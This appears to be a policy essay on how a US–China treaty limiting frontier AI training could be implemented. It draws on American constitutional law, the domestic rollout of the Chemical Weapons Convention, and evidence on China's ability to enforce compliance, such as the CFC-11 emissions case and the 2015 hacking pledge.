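The federal government had licensed American nuclear plants for decades before international inspectors got regular access to them. The Non-Proliferation Treaty did not require the United States, as a nuclear-weapon state, to accept inspection. President Johnson offered in 1967 to accept it at civilian sites, partly because countries such as West Germany and Japan feared that inspection would put their nuclear industries at a commercial disadvantage. The resulting agreement excludes sites of direct national security significance, and it did not require the government to take back any privately owned reactor.

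One nuclear episode fits the fear of state control much better. In June 1946 the United States proposed the Baruch Plan, under which an international authority would own or manage every nuclear activity that could threaten world security. The Acheson-Lilienthal Report, which inspired the plan, had concluded that inspection could not work on its own while nations remained free to carry out the dangerous activities themselves. The Soviet Union rejected the plan, which would have excluded private companies from the most dangerous parts of the industry. The same reasoning could apply to AI. If negotiators decided that inspectors could not reliably detect forbidden training, some would propose putting all frontier training in one place under public ownership.

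The dates also contradict part of the claim that governments keep control once they have it. The state monopoly on reactors lasted eight years, and the monopoly on fuel lasted eighteen. Licensing and secrecy have lasted much longer. Commercial reactors in the United States have needed a federal licence since 1954, and the 1946 statute's strict secrecy rules for nuclear weapons information are still in force.

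Space and nuclear power are imperfect precedents because governments dominated both technologies at the start and let companies in later, while frontier AI began in private hands. The American railways are a closer precedent. The federal government took them over in December 1917, during the First World War, and returned them to their owners in March 1920, when Congress also strengthened federal regulation of them. In both the railway and nuclear industries, the government gave up direct control fairly quickly but kept its regulatory powers. Americans who worry about a treaty therefore have more reason to expect permanent licensing than permanent nationalisation.

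### State control without a treaty

A fair assessment compares a treaty with what would happen without one, and the American government tightened its control over AI considerably in 2026 with no treaty in force. On 25 June, Helberg told other governments that they should not approach AI "primarily through the lens of restriction". The next day, OpenAI held back GPT-5.6 at his own government's request.

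Rivalry with China gives Washington a reason to control its AI developers even without a treaty. In his 2024 essay *Situational Awareness*, the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner predicted that the government would become deeply involved in a national AI project by 2027 or 2028, because it would not leave such a powerful technology to start-ups while China was racing to catch up. Later that year, a congressional commission on China recommended a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project. Both wanted the United States to win the race, and both saw a larger role for the state without a treaty. An agreement that slowed the race might remove some of this pressure, but not all of it, because each government would still want to protect its best models from theft and to be ready in case the other cheated.

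Opponents of a treaty can reply that control without one is easier to undo. The Commerce Department lifted its restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5 within weeks and did not have to justify the decision to any other country. Under a treaty that covered such models, Washington might have had to persuade Beijing before relaxing the same rule, or risk a breach. An implementing statute would also create an agency with a budget, staff and routine work, and people who depend on the agency would defend it. The United States could withdraw from the treaty, but withdrawal would not automatically repeal the statute. The precedents give this reply some support, since licensing is the form of control that has tended to last.

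A treaty could also restrain officials. American developers now face unpublished testing rules and sudden orders, and they might prefer a published threshold that told them in advance which training runs needed approval. A statute with thresholds like those in the 2025 draft would give judges a clearer standard than Lutnick's letter did. If the same limits applied to every developer, officials would find it harder to use safety rules to punish a company over a military contract dispute.

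But this benefit is less certain than it looks, because treaties usually set only the minimum a government must do. Even if a treaty covered only training runs above a certain size, the US government could still require approval for smaller ones. To protect developers, negotiators would have to add separate provisions, such as a deadline for each decision or a ban on using inspection data for other purposes, and neither government has an obvious reason to insist on them.

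Congress could write an expiry date into the implementing statute, so that officials would lose their new powers unless a later Congress renewed them. This would answer much of the worry about permanent control. It would also give China reason to doubt the agreement, because American developers could become free to resume training on a date known in advance, while the treaty still bound both countries.

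## What American law requires before a treaty can bind a private developer

An American promise can expire or lapse in other ways, but it first has to take effect. A president's signature on a treaty does not oblige OpenAI or Google to do anything. Binding a private developer usually requires the Senate's consent, a statute passed by both houses of Congress and rules from an agency, and the resulting duty may then have to survive a lawsuit.

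### From signature to a company's duty

Under Article II of the Constitution, the president can make a treaty only with the consent of two-thirds of the senators present, or 67 if all 100 vote. Presidents often use executive agreements instead. Congress approves some of these by a simple majority in each house, as it did the 1972 interim agreement with the Soviet Union on nuclear missiles. Others rest on the president's own powers.

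An agreement that the president makes alone can occasionally change the rights of private companies. In 1981 the Supreme Court upheld orders that suspended American companies' claims against Iran under the deal that freed the US embassy hostages. But the Court relied on related statutes and on Congress's long acceptance of such settlements. A presidential ban on training AI models would have no comparable history of congressional acceptance.

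When it approved the Chemical Weapons Convention, the U.S. Senate (1997) also declared that it would consider agreements limiting American armaments "in a militarily significant manner" only as treaties. Later Senates can ignore this declaration, and an older statute lets Congress authorise such limits by ordinary legislation. It is unclear whether a ceiling on commercial AI training would count as a limit on armaments. Opponents of a ceiling would probably argue that it would, because a treaty needs more Senate votes than ordinary legislation.

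Even a treaty the Senate has approved may have no direct effect inside the country. Lawyers call a treaty self-executing if courts can apply it without a further statute, and *Medellín v. Texas* (2008) is the leading case on which treaties qualify. Texas police had not told José Medellín, a Mexican citizen later sentenced to death, that he could contact his consulate. In 2004 the International Court of Justice ruled that the United States must review his conviction and about fifty others, and President George W. Bush told state courts to comply. The Supreme Court held that the state courts did not have to. Under the UN Charter each member "undertakes to comply" with the international court's decisions, which the majority read as a commitment to future political action. The majority added that a president cannot turn such a commitment into domestic law without Congress. Texas executed Medellín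 in August 2008, which put the United States in breach of international law.

Most of the duties in the 2025 draft agreement on AI would probably fail the same test. A promise "to not permit" forbidden training sets a goal for a government but gives a judge no penalty or procedure to apply. Lawyers also generally agree that a treaty cannot create a federal crime by itself. Congress would have to pass a law to implement the agreement, and an agency would then have to write and enforce rules under that law.

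Existing statutes are unlikely to be enough. In *Governing AI R&D*, Mark and Scher (2025) expect courts to demand new legislation under the major questions doctrine, which requires clear authority from Congress for agency decisions of great economic and political significance. (Aaron Scher also worked on the draft agreement, so he does not oppose strict limits.) They also worry that ordinary rule-making is too slow for AI. An agency carrying out a treaty might be able to skip public comment, because the law on rule-making exempts foreign affairs, but a company could challenge this in court.

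### How each kind of commitment ends

The commitments that are quickest to make are usually also the quickest to abandon.

| Form | Who creates it | How it can end |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Treaty | President and two-thirds of the Senate | The president gives notice, or Congress overrides it inside the country with a later statute |
| Executive agreement with congressional approval | President and a majority in each house | The president usually gives notice, or Congress repeals its approval |
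| Executive agreement on the president's own authority | President | The same president or the next one withdraws |
| Implementing statute | Congress and the president | Congress repeals it, lets it expire or stops funding it |
| Agency rule | An agency with power from Congress | The agency replaces it, or a court strikes it down |
| Executive order | President | A new order revokes it, sometimes on a new president's first day |

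Congress can override a treaty by passing a later statute, as it did to treaties with China in 1888. Treaties of 1868 and 1880 protected the right of Chinese labourers already living in the United States to leave and return, but the 1888 statute cancelled their return certificates. Chae Chan Ping, a labourer from San Francisco, was at sea on his way back when it passed, and officials refused to let him land. The Supreme Court accepted in 1889 that the statute conflicted with the treaties, but held that it prevailed because it came later. American courts still follow this rule.

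A president can also leave a treaty without asking the Senate. In 1978 Jimmy Carter gave notice that he was ending the defence treaty with Taiwan, as Beijing had demanded. Senator Barry Goldwater sued, and the Supreme Court dismissed the case without deciding who holds the power to end a treaty. Later presidents left the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in 2002 and the treaty on intermediate-range missiles in 2019, each after six months' notice.

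American AI policy has already changed this way. In October 2023, President Biden used the Defense Production Act to order developers to report training runs above 10²⁶ operations. Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, the day he returned to office.

Beijing therefore has its own reason to doubt American promises. Washington fears that China would break a treaty in secret, but Beijing has more reason to fear that the United States would leave openly and lawfully, perhaps after an election, and that American developers would then resume training with better chips. Beijing would at least get some warning. It would also have good reason to insist on a statute, since a president cannot repeal one alone, but a president is less able to promise a statute than any other part of the bargain.

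### Searching a data centre

The Fourth Amendment's limits on searches protect companies as well as people, and they shaped the American chemical weapons draft of 1984. In *The Chemical Weapons Convention: Effects on the U.S. Chemical Industry*, the Office of Technology Assessment (1993), which then did research for Congress, expected most companies to consent to inspection but thought there would probably be a few refusals among thousands of plants.

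If a company refuses a routine inspection, officials can apply for an administrative warrant. The Supreme Court set the standard in 1978, in *Marshall v. Barlow's*, after an Idaho businessman turned away a workplace safety inspector. Officials must show a judge that they chose the business under a general plan with neutral criteria, but they do not need evidence of a crime. Inspections of declared data centres under an AI treaty could meet this standard fairly easily, because inspectors could choose sites by number of chips and the date of the last visit.

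Officials need no warrant to inspect a business in a closely regulated industry if the inspections are necessary, and regular enough that owners expect them. In 2015 the Court counted only four such industries (alcohol, firearms, mining and scrapyards) and refused to add hotels. Data centres would probably not qualify today.

The Office of Technology Assessment described a way around the warrant requirement for chemical plants, suggested by Edward Tanzman, a legal scholar at a federal laboratory. If federal officials inspected the plants often enough, the industry would become closely regulated, and international inspectors could then enter without warrants too. The office thought this unrealistic because it would take thousands of domestic inspections to justify far fewer international ones. It would be more practical for AI, since there are far fewer large training clusters than chemical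 plants. The Fourth Amendment could therefore give Washington a reason to regulate AI developers more heavily, because doing so would make it easier to let foreign inspectors in.

Congress could also require companies to consent to monitoring before they get permission to train. That would help with companies that apply, but not with a hidden cluster whose owner never applied.

Challenge inspections are harder because they rest on suspicion. If the owner objects, officials need a criminal warrant, which requires probable cause to believe that a search will find evidence of an offence. The 2025 draft would give them 24 hours, whereas the chemical convention allows 102 hours before inspectors must get some access to an undeclared site. A judge can issue a warrant within hours, so officials would probably struggle more to gather enough evidence for one than to meet the deadline. If China requested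 the inspection, an American judge would have to find its reasons persuasive, and Beijing might have to reveal how it knew about the site.

Under the Fifth Amendment, an engineer who had worked on a forbidden training run could refuse to answer inspectors' questions, because the answers might lead to a prosecution. The Office of Technology Assessment discussed one partial remedy, a promise not to prosecute unrelated offences using what inspectors learn. This would reassure a company that had obeyed the treaty but broken some other law, though it would not protect the engineer.

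### Trade secrets and idle chips

The Fifth Amendment also requires the government to compensate owners when it takes private property by eminent domain. This rule requires payment for some treaty duties but does not prohibit them.

In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), the Supreme Court held that trade secrets can be property. Monsanto had given the Environmental Protection Agency test data on its pesticides and objected to rules that let the agency disclose the data or use it to assess rivals' products. The Court found that this could be a taking if Monsanto had submitted the data while the law promised secrecy, but not if it had done so after Congress changed the rules, because Monsanto then knew the new terms and still chose to seek registration.

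An AI statute could use this distinction by telling developers in advance what inspectors would see. Developers would then have a weaker claim over code they wrote afterward than over secrets they already had. But the *Monsanto* reasoning depends on the company getting something in return. In 2015 the Court refused to treat permission to sell raisins as a special benefit for which the government could demand part of the crop. A court might see permission to train a model the same way.

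It is less certain who pays if a foreign inspector steals a trade secret. The Office of Technology Assessment found that lawyers disagreed about whether the American government would be responsible. It also noted that theft would be hard to prove, because a company might know only that a foreign rival had started selling a suspiciously similar product. The office was particularly concerned about inspectors with links to state-run industries, who might pass information home. But it found that no country or operator had ever complained that the International Atomic Energy Agency had leaked a trade secret.

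Congress gave chemical companies more protection than the Constitution clearly required. It created a procedure for claiming compensation from the federal government when inspectors cause the loss of a company's secret. The Senate also required the president to withhold half of the American contribution to the inspectors' organisation if an employee leaked a secret, the organisation refused to lift that employee's immunity, and the company got no other satisfactory settlement. Both measures could be copied for AI, but a stolen training method could be worth far more than a chemical recipe, and withholding dues would be a trivial penalty for China if it had obtained such a method.

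Under the reasoning of a 1958 Supreme Court decision, a developer that had to stop large training runs would probably get no compensation, particularly if it could still use its chips to run existing models. The government had ordered gold mines to close in 1942 so that miners and equipment could go to more useful wartime work, and the Court held that it owed the owners nothing because it had not taken possession of the mines. If the government collected a developer's chips, it would have to pay for them. Requiring monitoring equipment could also entitle the developer to compensation, because the Court treats even a small permanent installation on private property as a taking, but Congress might avoid this by making the equipment a condition of a licence.

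### Publishing research and model weights

A duty to keep AI research secret would be open to challenge under the First Amendment, which protects speech. Mark and Scher argue that the amendment probably covers the algorithms people write to train a model, but not the model's weights, the numbers that training produces. Engineers read and discuss algorithms, but nobody reads billions of weights to learn what another person thinks, so Mark and Scher compare the weights to the machine-readable form of a program.

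Their main precedent is a 1990s case in which Daniel Bernstein, then a graduate student, wanted to publish an encryption program called Snuffle, which export rules treated as a munition. Lower courts sided with him, but the case never reached the Supreme Court and does not bind other judges. The distinction between algorithms and weights is therefore plausible but untested. A developer could reply that people use models to write and speak, so a ban on releasing weights also restricts what they can say. Mark and Scher themselves think the First Amendment probably protects text that people produce with a model.

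They still expect courts to accept a licensing system for releasing models if it has proper procedural safeguards. The Supreme Court has allowed film licensing on similar terms, including a quick decision and prompt review by a judge.

Classifying research as secret would be much harder to defend. A government order that stops publication in advance is a prior restraint, which courts presume to be unconstitutional. To justify one, the government would have to show that publication would cause direct, immediate and irreparable harm. In 1979 a federal judge blocked *The Progressive* magazine from publishing an article on how a hydrogen bomb works, but the government dropped the case six months later, after a newspaper printed similar information. The government might find it harder to persuade a judge that a more efficient way to train a language model was as immediate a threat.

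The 2025 draft would go beyond secrecy and stop some research altogether. Congress could describe this as a limit on experiments, which have less protection than publications. But some advances need only a whiteboard and a small computer, and banning that kind of research comes close to banning the discussion of ideas. The training ceiling is much easier to defend because it limits how much computation a company performs, regardless of what the company wants to say.

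### How the chemical convention reached American plants

The Chemical Weapons Convention is the best American test of these rules because it let international inspectors into ordinary private factories. The United States signed it on 13 January 1993. The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *U.S. Capability to Monitor Compliance with the Chemical Weapons Convention* (1994) explains that the drafters delayed the convention's entry into force by at least two years, partly to give countries time to pass the necessary laws. The United States passed its own almost six years after signing.

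President Clinton sent the convention to the Senate in November 1993. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Chemical Weapons Convention*, a 2003 report for Congress, the convention's supporters postponed a vote in September 1996 because they were not sure they would win. The Senate approved it on 24 April 1997, by 74 votes to 26, five days before it took effect.

The opponents' case resembled current objections to an AI treaty. In 1996 the Heritage Foundation argued that outsiders could not reliably detect cheating, and quoted the director of central intelligence, James Woolsey, who had told senators that he lacked high confidence in his agencies' ability to detect it. The foundation expected violations to go unpunished because Russia and China could veto action at the UN Security Council. It also objected to the convention's formal equality, which gave the United States the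 same rights and duties as Costa Rica despite American military responsibilities around the world.

Most large chemical companies disagreed and supported the convention. They worried about costs and industrial espionage, but they had helped shape its confidentiality rules, and the Office of Technology Assessment thought easier exports to other members would give them a strong incentive to back it. AI developers would gain less from a limit on training because it would not open a new market to them.

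The Senate attached 28 conditions to its approval, partly because the convention's main text allows no reservations, the formal exceptions that countries often add to treaties. Senators had proposed 33 conditions but struck out five that would have kept the president from ratifying, according to the Arms Control Association's *Summary of the Senate Resolution of Ratification*. One of the remaining conditions declared that the convention served American interests only if every party strictly complied, "measured by performance and not by efforts, intentions, or commitments to comply".

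The United States soon failed that standard. Each party had 30 days to declare its relevant industrial sites, but American companies had no legal duty to supply the information. The Senate passed an implementing bill unanimously in May 1997. The House then combined it with sanctions over Iran's missile programme, and Clinton vetoed the package. The implementing provisions became law only in October 1998, as part of a large spending act. Clinton divided the work among federal departments in June 1999, and the Commerce Department published its rules later that year.

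The department's Bureau of Industry and Security dates the first industry declarations to March 2000, almost three years after the deadline. *Chemical and biological weapon developments and arms control*, a chapter from the Stockholm research institute SIPRI, puts them in April and says the United States was in "technical noncompliance" until then. International inspectors visited the first American industrial site in May, more than seven years after the signing.

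Congress and the executive branch caused nearly all of this delay before any company had an inspection to challenge, although the Office of Technology Assessment had feared that lawsuits would delay the convention. Industry supported the convention, so an AI treaty that developers opposed could easily take longer.

### What Congress allowed inspectors to do

The 1998 Act follows the constitutional rules closely. Under the U.S. Code's *Sec. 6725* (2012), officials must first ask for the owner's consent. If the owner refuses a routine inspection, under the Code a judge "shall promptly issue" an administrative warrant once the government files the required sworn statement. A challenge inspection without consent requires a criminal warrant, and the government must give the judge the requesting country's evidence or reasons. The U.S. Code's *Title 22—Foreign Relations and Intercourse* also makes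 it unlawful to obstruct an authorised inspection.

These warrant rules probably did little to weaken the convention, which lets a country take its constitution into account during a challenge inspection. The Office of Technology Assessment concluded that the United States would not be in breach if a judge refused a warrant on constitutional grounds. If an AI treaty had no similar clause, such a refusal would put the United States in breach.

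Congress also added limits that the Constitution did not require:

- The president can refuse any inspection that may threaten national security, although the convention gives no country that right.
- No sample that inspectors collect in the United States may go to a foreign laboratory.
- The government cannot make its contractors waive their constitutional rights in order to win a contract.
- Some chemicals outside the convention's control lists are exempt from reporting and inspection.

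According to the Congressional Research Service, supporters of the convention called some of these provisions "treaty-breaking" and feared that other countries would copy them. Issues in Science and Technology's *Stay the Course on Chemical Weapons Ban* argues that inspectors would rarely need to send samples abroad, but that detailed analysis of those samples might be crucial to showing whether a country had cheated. It adds that the Pentagon, the intelligence agencies and the chemical industry had all accepted the inspection rules. The demand for weaker rules came largely from Congress.

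These limits weakened American compliance more on paper than in practice. There is no public record of any country requesting a challenge inspection under the convention, so no president appears to have used the power to refuse one. That power could still make requesting an inspection seem pointless. *The Chemical Weapons Convention: Has It Enhanced U.S. Security?*, an Arms Control Association article from around 2001, argued that the United States had weakened the convention by failing to meet its own obligations and by not using challenge inspections against others.

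Similar limits would do more harm to an AI treaty. The closest equivalent of a chemical sample is a copy of the training code or the logs that record what a cluster has computed. If Congress barred inspectors from taking these out of the country, specialists in Beijing could not check the inspectors' conclusions. The 2025 draft, by contrast, would send both governments everything inspectors learn. If an American president could refuse any inspection on security grounds, China would want the same right.

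### What inspections cost

The opponents' cost estimates were too high, at least for the inspectors' organisation. The Heritage Foundation expected the organisation to cost about $200 million a year, with the United States paying $50 million. The organisation's 2004 budget was $86.5 million, and the American share was about $19 million.

The Office of Technology Assessment gave a wide range for what an inspection would cost a company. The company that hosted the first American trial inspection reported spending $10,000, or about 100 hours of staff time. The Pentagon estimated $200,000 to $500,000 for a large, complex site with secret work, but the office suspected this was exaggerated. An outside expert cited by the Heritage Foundation put the total for American industry at $20 million to $200 million a year, and at more than $1 billion if the protections for business secrets failed.

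Inspections were infrequent. Goldman, a Commerce Department official, counted 35 between May 2000 and September 2002, and the Bureau of Industry and Security counted 67 by February 2006, or about twelve a year. At the Pentagon's highest figure, twelve inspections would cost companies $6 million a year. This total excludes paperwork and preparations at plants that inspectors never visited, but it is well below $20 million.

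The chemical figures are of little use for estimating the cost of continuous monitoring at a data centre, because a challenge inspection of a chemical site lasts at most 84 hours unless the host agrees to extend it. The 2025 draft would keep monitors on site for as long as a cluster operated.

### A poisoned doorknob and the treaty power

The most important court case about the 1998 Act arose from a personal dispute and did not involve a chemical company. Carol Anne Bond, a microbiologist in Pennsylvania, learned that her husband had made her best friend pregnant. She spread toxic powder on surfaces around the friend's home and car, which gave the friend a small burn on her thumb. Federal prosecutors charged Bond with using a chemical weapon, which the Act defines to include almost any chemical that can harm people.

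Bond argued that this was a local crime for Pennsylvania to punish and that a treaty could not give Congress power over it. Her argument threatened *Missouri v. Holland*, a 1920 decision that had allowed Congress to protect migratory birds in order to carry out a treaty, even if it could not have done so otherwise. In *Bond v. United States* (2014), all nine justices voted to overturn her conviction. Six found that Congress had not clearly meant the Act to cover such a crime, so they did not decide the constitutional question. The other three would have struck down the provision.

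The 1920 decision therefore still stands, though perhaps not very securely. Overruling it would make little difference to large AI developers, because Congress can regulate a national commercial industry without a treaty. *Bond* is more relevant to how Congress words the law. A ban on "dangerous AI research" would invite judges to exempt students, small laboratories and anyone else they thought Congress did not mean to cover, while a numerical limit on computation would leave them less room to make such exceptions.

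### Why the chemical law lasted

The United States was slow to begin complying with the chemical convention, but it has continued to comply. Presidents of both parties have kept the country in it, and the Bureau of Industry and Security still tells companies how to prepare for inspections. The United States finished destroying its declared chemical weapons in July 2023, sixteen years after the original deadline.

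The Senate's conditions may have contributed by winning over doubtful senators. Trent Lott, the Republican leader, announced his support after Clinton promised in writing that he would be prepared to withdraw if other countries abused certain parts of the convention. The statute probably helped too, because it made inspections an ordinary part of business. But the United States also had little reason to leave. In 1985, before the convention existed, Congress had ordered most of the stockpile destroyed, and in 1991 President George H. W. Bush had decided to rely on conventional forces to deter chemical attacks.

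An AI treaty would restrict a technology that both governments consider essential, so the pressure to leave would be much greater. A statute would slow an American exit less than it might seem to, because a president could withdraw from the treaty and ask Congress to repeal the statute, and the companies subject to it would have good reason to support repeal.

The chemical precedent also suggests that an AI treaty that took effect before Congress acted could, for a time, bind only Chinese developers. Negotiators could avoid this by delaying the limits until both countries had passed the necessary laws and shown that officials could enforce them. Judging by the chemical convention, that could take years, and developers in both countries could keep training larger models in the meantime.

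## Whether Beijing can make its developers comply, and whether outsiders could tell

China would probably pass the necessary rules sooner than the United States. It would then have difficulty getting companies and local officials to follow the rules, and convincing other countries that they were complying.

People who discuss Chinese "state control" usually combine three claims: that the leadership wants developers to obey a treaty, that it can make them obey, and that foreigners would find out if they didn't. Any of these can be false while the others are true. In the 2010s, Chinese factories broke an environmental treaty that Beijing seems to have wanted them to keep, and foreign scientists noticed. Beijing also promised that decade to stop commercial hacking by its own agencies. It could presumably control them, so the doubt was whether it wanted the hacking to stop.

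### From ratification to regulation

Under China's constitution, the Standing Committee of the National People's Congress decides whether to ratify treaties and important agreements. The committee has fewer than 200 members, meets about every two months, and is not known to have rejected a treaty that the leadership wanted.

China's constitution does not say whether courts must apply a ratified treaty directly. A few statutes, such as the civil procedure law, give treaties priority in their own field. In other fields, the government implements treaties through new laws or through regulations from the State Council, China's cabinet. The State Council issued rules on controlled chemicals in December 1995, sixteen months before the Chemical Weapons Convention took effect. The United States passed its implementing act eighteen months after the convention took effect. China could also impose a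 training ceiling by regulation, although prison sentences for breaking it would need a law.

The Foreign Relations Law of 2023 requires the state to carry out its treaties in good faith and without harming China's sovereignty, security or public interests. An official who wanted to keep inspectors out of a data centre could cite the second requirement, much as an American president can refuse a chemical inspection on security grounds.

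### Many agencies and no clear evaluator

Several agencies would share the work of making developers comply. The Cyberspace Administration registers AI services, the industry ministry sets technical standards, and the National Development and Reform Commission plans data centres and other infrastructure. The science ministry funds research, the commerce ministry controls exports, and the police and intelligence ministries handle security. The armed forces follow commercial AI through their own channel.

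None of China's AI regulators clearly has the authority to judge whether a frontier model is dangerous, according to the Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* (2026). The people who can test models mostly work in institutes such as the Shanghai AI Laboratory, which cannot order companies to do anything. The China AI Safety and Development Association, which Beijing's foreign partners sometimes treat as an official safety institute, is a network of such institutes and does no testing itself.

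The Asia Society finds a similar gap in Washington, where the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tests models but has no power over their release. American testers are not well protected from politics either. In April 2026 the White House pushed out the centre's head, Collin Burns, after four days in the job because he had worked at Anthropic.

The foreign ministry, which would probably represent China in treaty talks, lacks the rank and budget to direct the other agencies. The commerce ministry has more power, but the National Development and Reform Commission, which ordered Meta and Manus to abandon their deal, can overrule it in sensitive cases. Responsibility is also divided at the top. Cai Qi, Xi's chief of staff, helps oversee the internet regulator, while Vice Premier Ding Xuexiang oversees science policy and economic planning. A treaty on training would fall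 under both men, so Xi might have to settle disputes between their agencies.

A promise to hold back dangerous models requires an agency that can recognise one, whereas a ceiling on computation requires the more ordinary administrative work of counting chips and checking how companies use them. Developers might still be reluctant to declare their computing clusters. The Asia Society says firms have reportedly resisted a similar effort by a new data agency under the commission to list the data that large companies hold.

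### Regulators who cannot refuse

Some proposals for AI treaties rely on independent national regulators with the power to shut down a training run. Critics reply that China has no such regulators and is unlikely to create them. Chinese agencies answer to the party leadership, which wants AI to succeed. Local governments do much of the daily enforcement, and their officials are judged partly on growth and investment. If a province's best-known company is an AI developer, local officials have reason to delay an inspection or accept an incomplete report. After enough such favours, the regulator would no longer know what the company was training.

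Air pollution shows how this happens. Beijing set targets for cleaner air in 2013 and wanted them met throughout, but for several years it could not trust its own measurements. Local governments in industrial provinces under-reported emissions and interfered with monitoring equipment. In Xi'an, environmental officials stuffed cotton gauze into the air intakes of monitoring stations, and a court later jailed them. Enforcement improved when the central government sent its own inspection teams, which did not depend on local officials.

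But there is also good evidence that Beijing can make its developers comply. Sheehan writes that China has built the world's most extensive AI regulations over the past four years without dramatically slowing innovation. Besides the 2023 registration rules, they include labels for AI-generated content and strict rules for companion chatbots. Companies can also act quickly. During the national college entrance exam in June 2025, Alibaba, ByteDance, Tencent and other developers switched off the features that let chatbots answer questions from photographs. It is unclear whether officials ordered this or the companies anticipated their wishes.

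But these rules concern products the public uses, which an official can check by opening an app, whereas a training run is much easier to hide.

China's ban on bitcoin mining is a closer comparison, because mining also uses specialised chips and a lot of electricity. Beijing began its crackdown in the spring of 2021. The Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance, which uses miners' internet addresses to estimate their location, put China's share of the world's mining at 46% in April, almost nothing in July and August, and 22% in September. The centre thought that some miners had continued in secret and at first hidden their location. The ban closed the big, open sites within months but left many smaller ones running.

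A treaty ceiling would mainly affect big sites, whose owners have far more to lose than a bitcoin miner. Beijing could probably stop DeepSeek or Alibaba from starting a very large run. It would have more trouble policing hundreds of smaller clusters under the 2025 draft agreement, whose reporting duty starts at just over sixteen advanced chips.

### The gas that should have disappeared

The best-measured test of Chinese compliance concerns CFC-11, an ozone-destroying gas that manufacturers used to make insulating foam. The Montreal Protocol required developing countries, including China, to stop producing it by 2010, and international funds helped pay for China's phase-out. Under the treaty, each party "shall ensure" that its production stays within the limit, so a government cannot excuse a breach by blaming private factories.

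Two scientific networks measure the gas CFC-11 at thirteen remote sites around the world. According to a factsheet from the US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration, NOAA (2021), its concentration should have fallen faster once production stopped. Instead, by 2013 it was falling more slowly. Scientists know roughly how long CFC-11 lasts in the air, so they could calculate global emissions from its concentration. The result pointed to unreported new production.

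To find the source, researchers used wind data to trace bursts of CFC-11 recorded at stations in Gosan, South Korea, and Hateruma, Japan. Much of the CFC-11 came from eastern China, mainly the provinces of Shandong and Hebei.

| Period | World emissions (thousand tonnes a year) | Eastern China (thousand tonnes a year) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2008–2012, before the rise | 56 ± 10 | 7.2 ± 1.5 |
| 2014–2017, during the rise | 70 ± 10 | 15 ± 4 |
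| 2019, after the response | 52 ± 10 | 5 ± 1 |

*A decline in emissions of CFC-11 and related chemicals* (Park, Western and colleagues, 2021) gives the regional figures. Old foam and refrigerators still leak CFC-11, so emissions would not have been zero even with perfect compliance. Changes in emissions of two related chemicals, one an ingredient of CFC-11 and the other usually made alongside it, also suggested that eastern China had been producing CFC-11 and not just releasing old stocks. Eastern China accounts for only part of the global rise, and NOAA says gaps in the observation network prevented scientists from locating the rest.

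Scientists publicly reported the rise in CFC-11 emissions in May 2018, about five years after it began. The Environmental Investigation Agency, a campaign group, then looked for the factories using the gas. According to its *New EIA report uncovers illegal CFC-11 production and use in China*, eighteen companies in ten provinces confirmed that they used it, and executives described this as common practice. Space Daily's *China to beef up CFC inspections as UN investigates illegal emissions* adds that foam factories were rarely inspected. One company told the group that local officials would phone before an inspection so that it could shut down.

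Beijing responded quickly once the matter became public. In August 2018 inspectors visited 1,172 companies. Cooling Post reports that they raided two illegal production sites and found CFC-11 in foam ingredients from ten suppliers. They also seized 29.9 tonnes of the gas and punished four companies that had used it.

Atmospheric measurements put the rise in eastern China's emissions at around 7,000 tonnes a year, so the inspectors seized less than half of one percent of a single year's increase. The two production sites were in Liaoning and Henan, not the provinces where the extra gas was coming from. Chinese officials had also caught some offenders earlier, and China Daily cites fourteen CFC-11 cases between 2010 and mid-2018, involving 84 tonnes. The government knew that some companies were breaking the rules but probably didn't know how many.

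The first official check of the foam makers was also unimpressive. The Chinese embassy in London wrote that investigators had examined nineteen companies and found CFC-11 at one, with six cases still open, according to the Environmental Investigation Agency's *Illegal CFC-11 production*. By then the companies had seen the press coverage and had time to clean up.

Emissions in eastern China fell anyway, returning to their earlier level by 2019. This drop made up about 60% of the global decline (plus or minus 30 percentage points). The 2018 raids may not fully explain it, because the air samples suggest that production began to fall in 2017 or early 2018. Beijing's general environmental inspections were already closing polluting factories at that time, possibly including some that made CFC-11.

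The other parties kept pressing China, and Climate Home News' *China faces pressure over illegal greenhouse gas production* reports that they involved the fund that had paid for phase-outs, which raised the possibility of financial penalties. A paper that UNEP, the UN's environment programme, circulated in 2019 set out China's promises of higher fines, better equipment for inspectors and a revised regulation in 2020, but the State Council did not finish the revision until December 2023. China also planned its own monitoring stations after officials admitted that they had found it hard to measure emissions or trace their source. The parties appear never to have formally declared China in breach.

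On this evidence, China failed to control its companies for several years and then largely succeeded. Beijing had little reason to protect factories that were saving money on foam. Without the foreign measurements, though, Beijing might have kept reporting full compliance, perhaps believing it was true.

### The 2015 promise on commercial hacking

On 25 September 2015, Barack Obama and Xi announced that neither government would "conduct or knowingly support" the cyber theft of trade secrets to help its companies. This was a political commitment, not a treaty, and it provided for regular meetings between ministers but no inspections.

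The promise used the same words for both countries but required much more of China. The American government has long said that its agencies spy for national security but do not pass foreign companies' secrets to American competitors. If that is true, the United States had to change almost nothing. China had to end a practice that American officials considered widespread and valuable, and accept a distinction between commercial and security spying that it had never recognised. It agreed partly because the Obama administration was preparing sanctions. American prosecutors had already charged five Chinese military officers with commercial hacking in May 2014.

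The most cited measurement of the effect is a June 2016 study by FireEye, an American security company that investigated break-ins for its customers. It covered 262 intrusions by 72 groups that FireEye believed were based in China. About sixty of the intrusions were active in February 2013, and fewer than ten in May 2016. FireEye sold protection against hackers, so it had no obvious commercial reason to exaggerate the decline.

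The promise may not have caused the decline, which began in mid-2014, more than a year before the announcement. The indictments may have contributed, and so may Xi's reorganisation of the armed forces, which brought scattered hacking units under tighter control. FireEye also warned that the remaining groups were more focused and skilled, so some of the apparent decline could be due to hackers getting better at avoiding detection.

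The dispute over compliance began almost at once. In October 2015 another security company, CrowdStrike, said hackers linked to the Chinese government had tried to break into at least seven American technology and drug companies since the announcement. In November 2018 a senior official of the National Security Agency said China had gone well beyond the agreement's limits. A month later American prosecutors charged two employees of a Chinese company with a hacking campaign against more than 45 technology companies and government agencies. According to the indictment, the men acted in association with a local office of the intelligence ministry. China denied the charges.

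Part of the problem was that the promise covered only theft intended to help a company, and a stolen aircraft design could help either a manufacturer or the air force. American investigators could show who had broken in and what they had taken, but they had much more trouble showing why. Because a private company did the hacking, it was even harder to say what the Chinese state had done.

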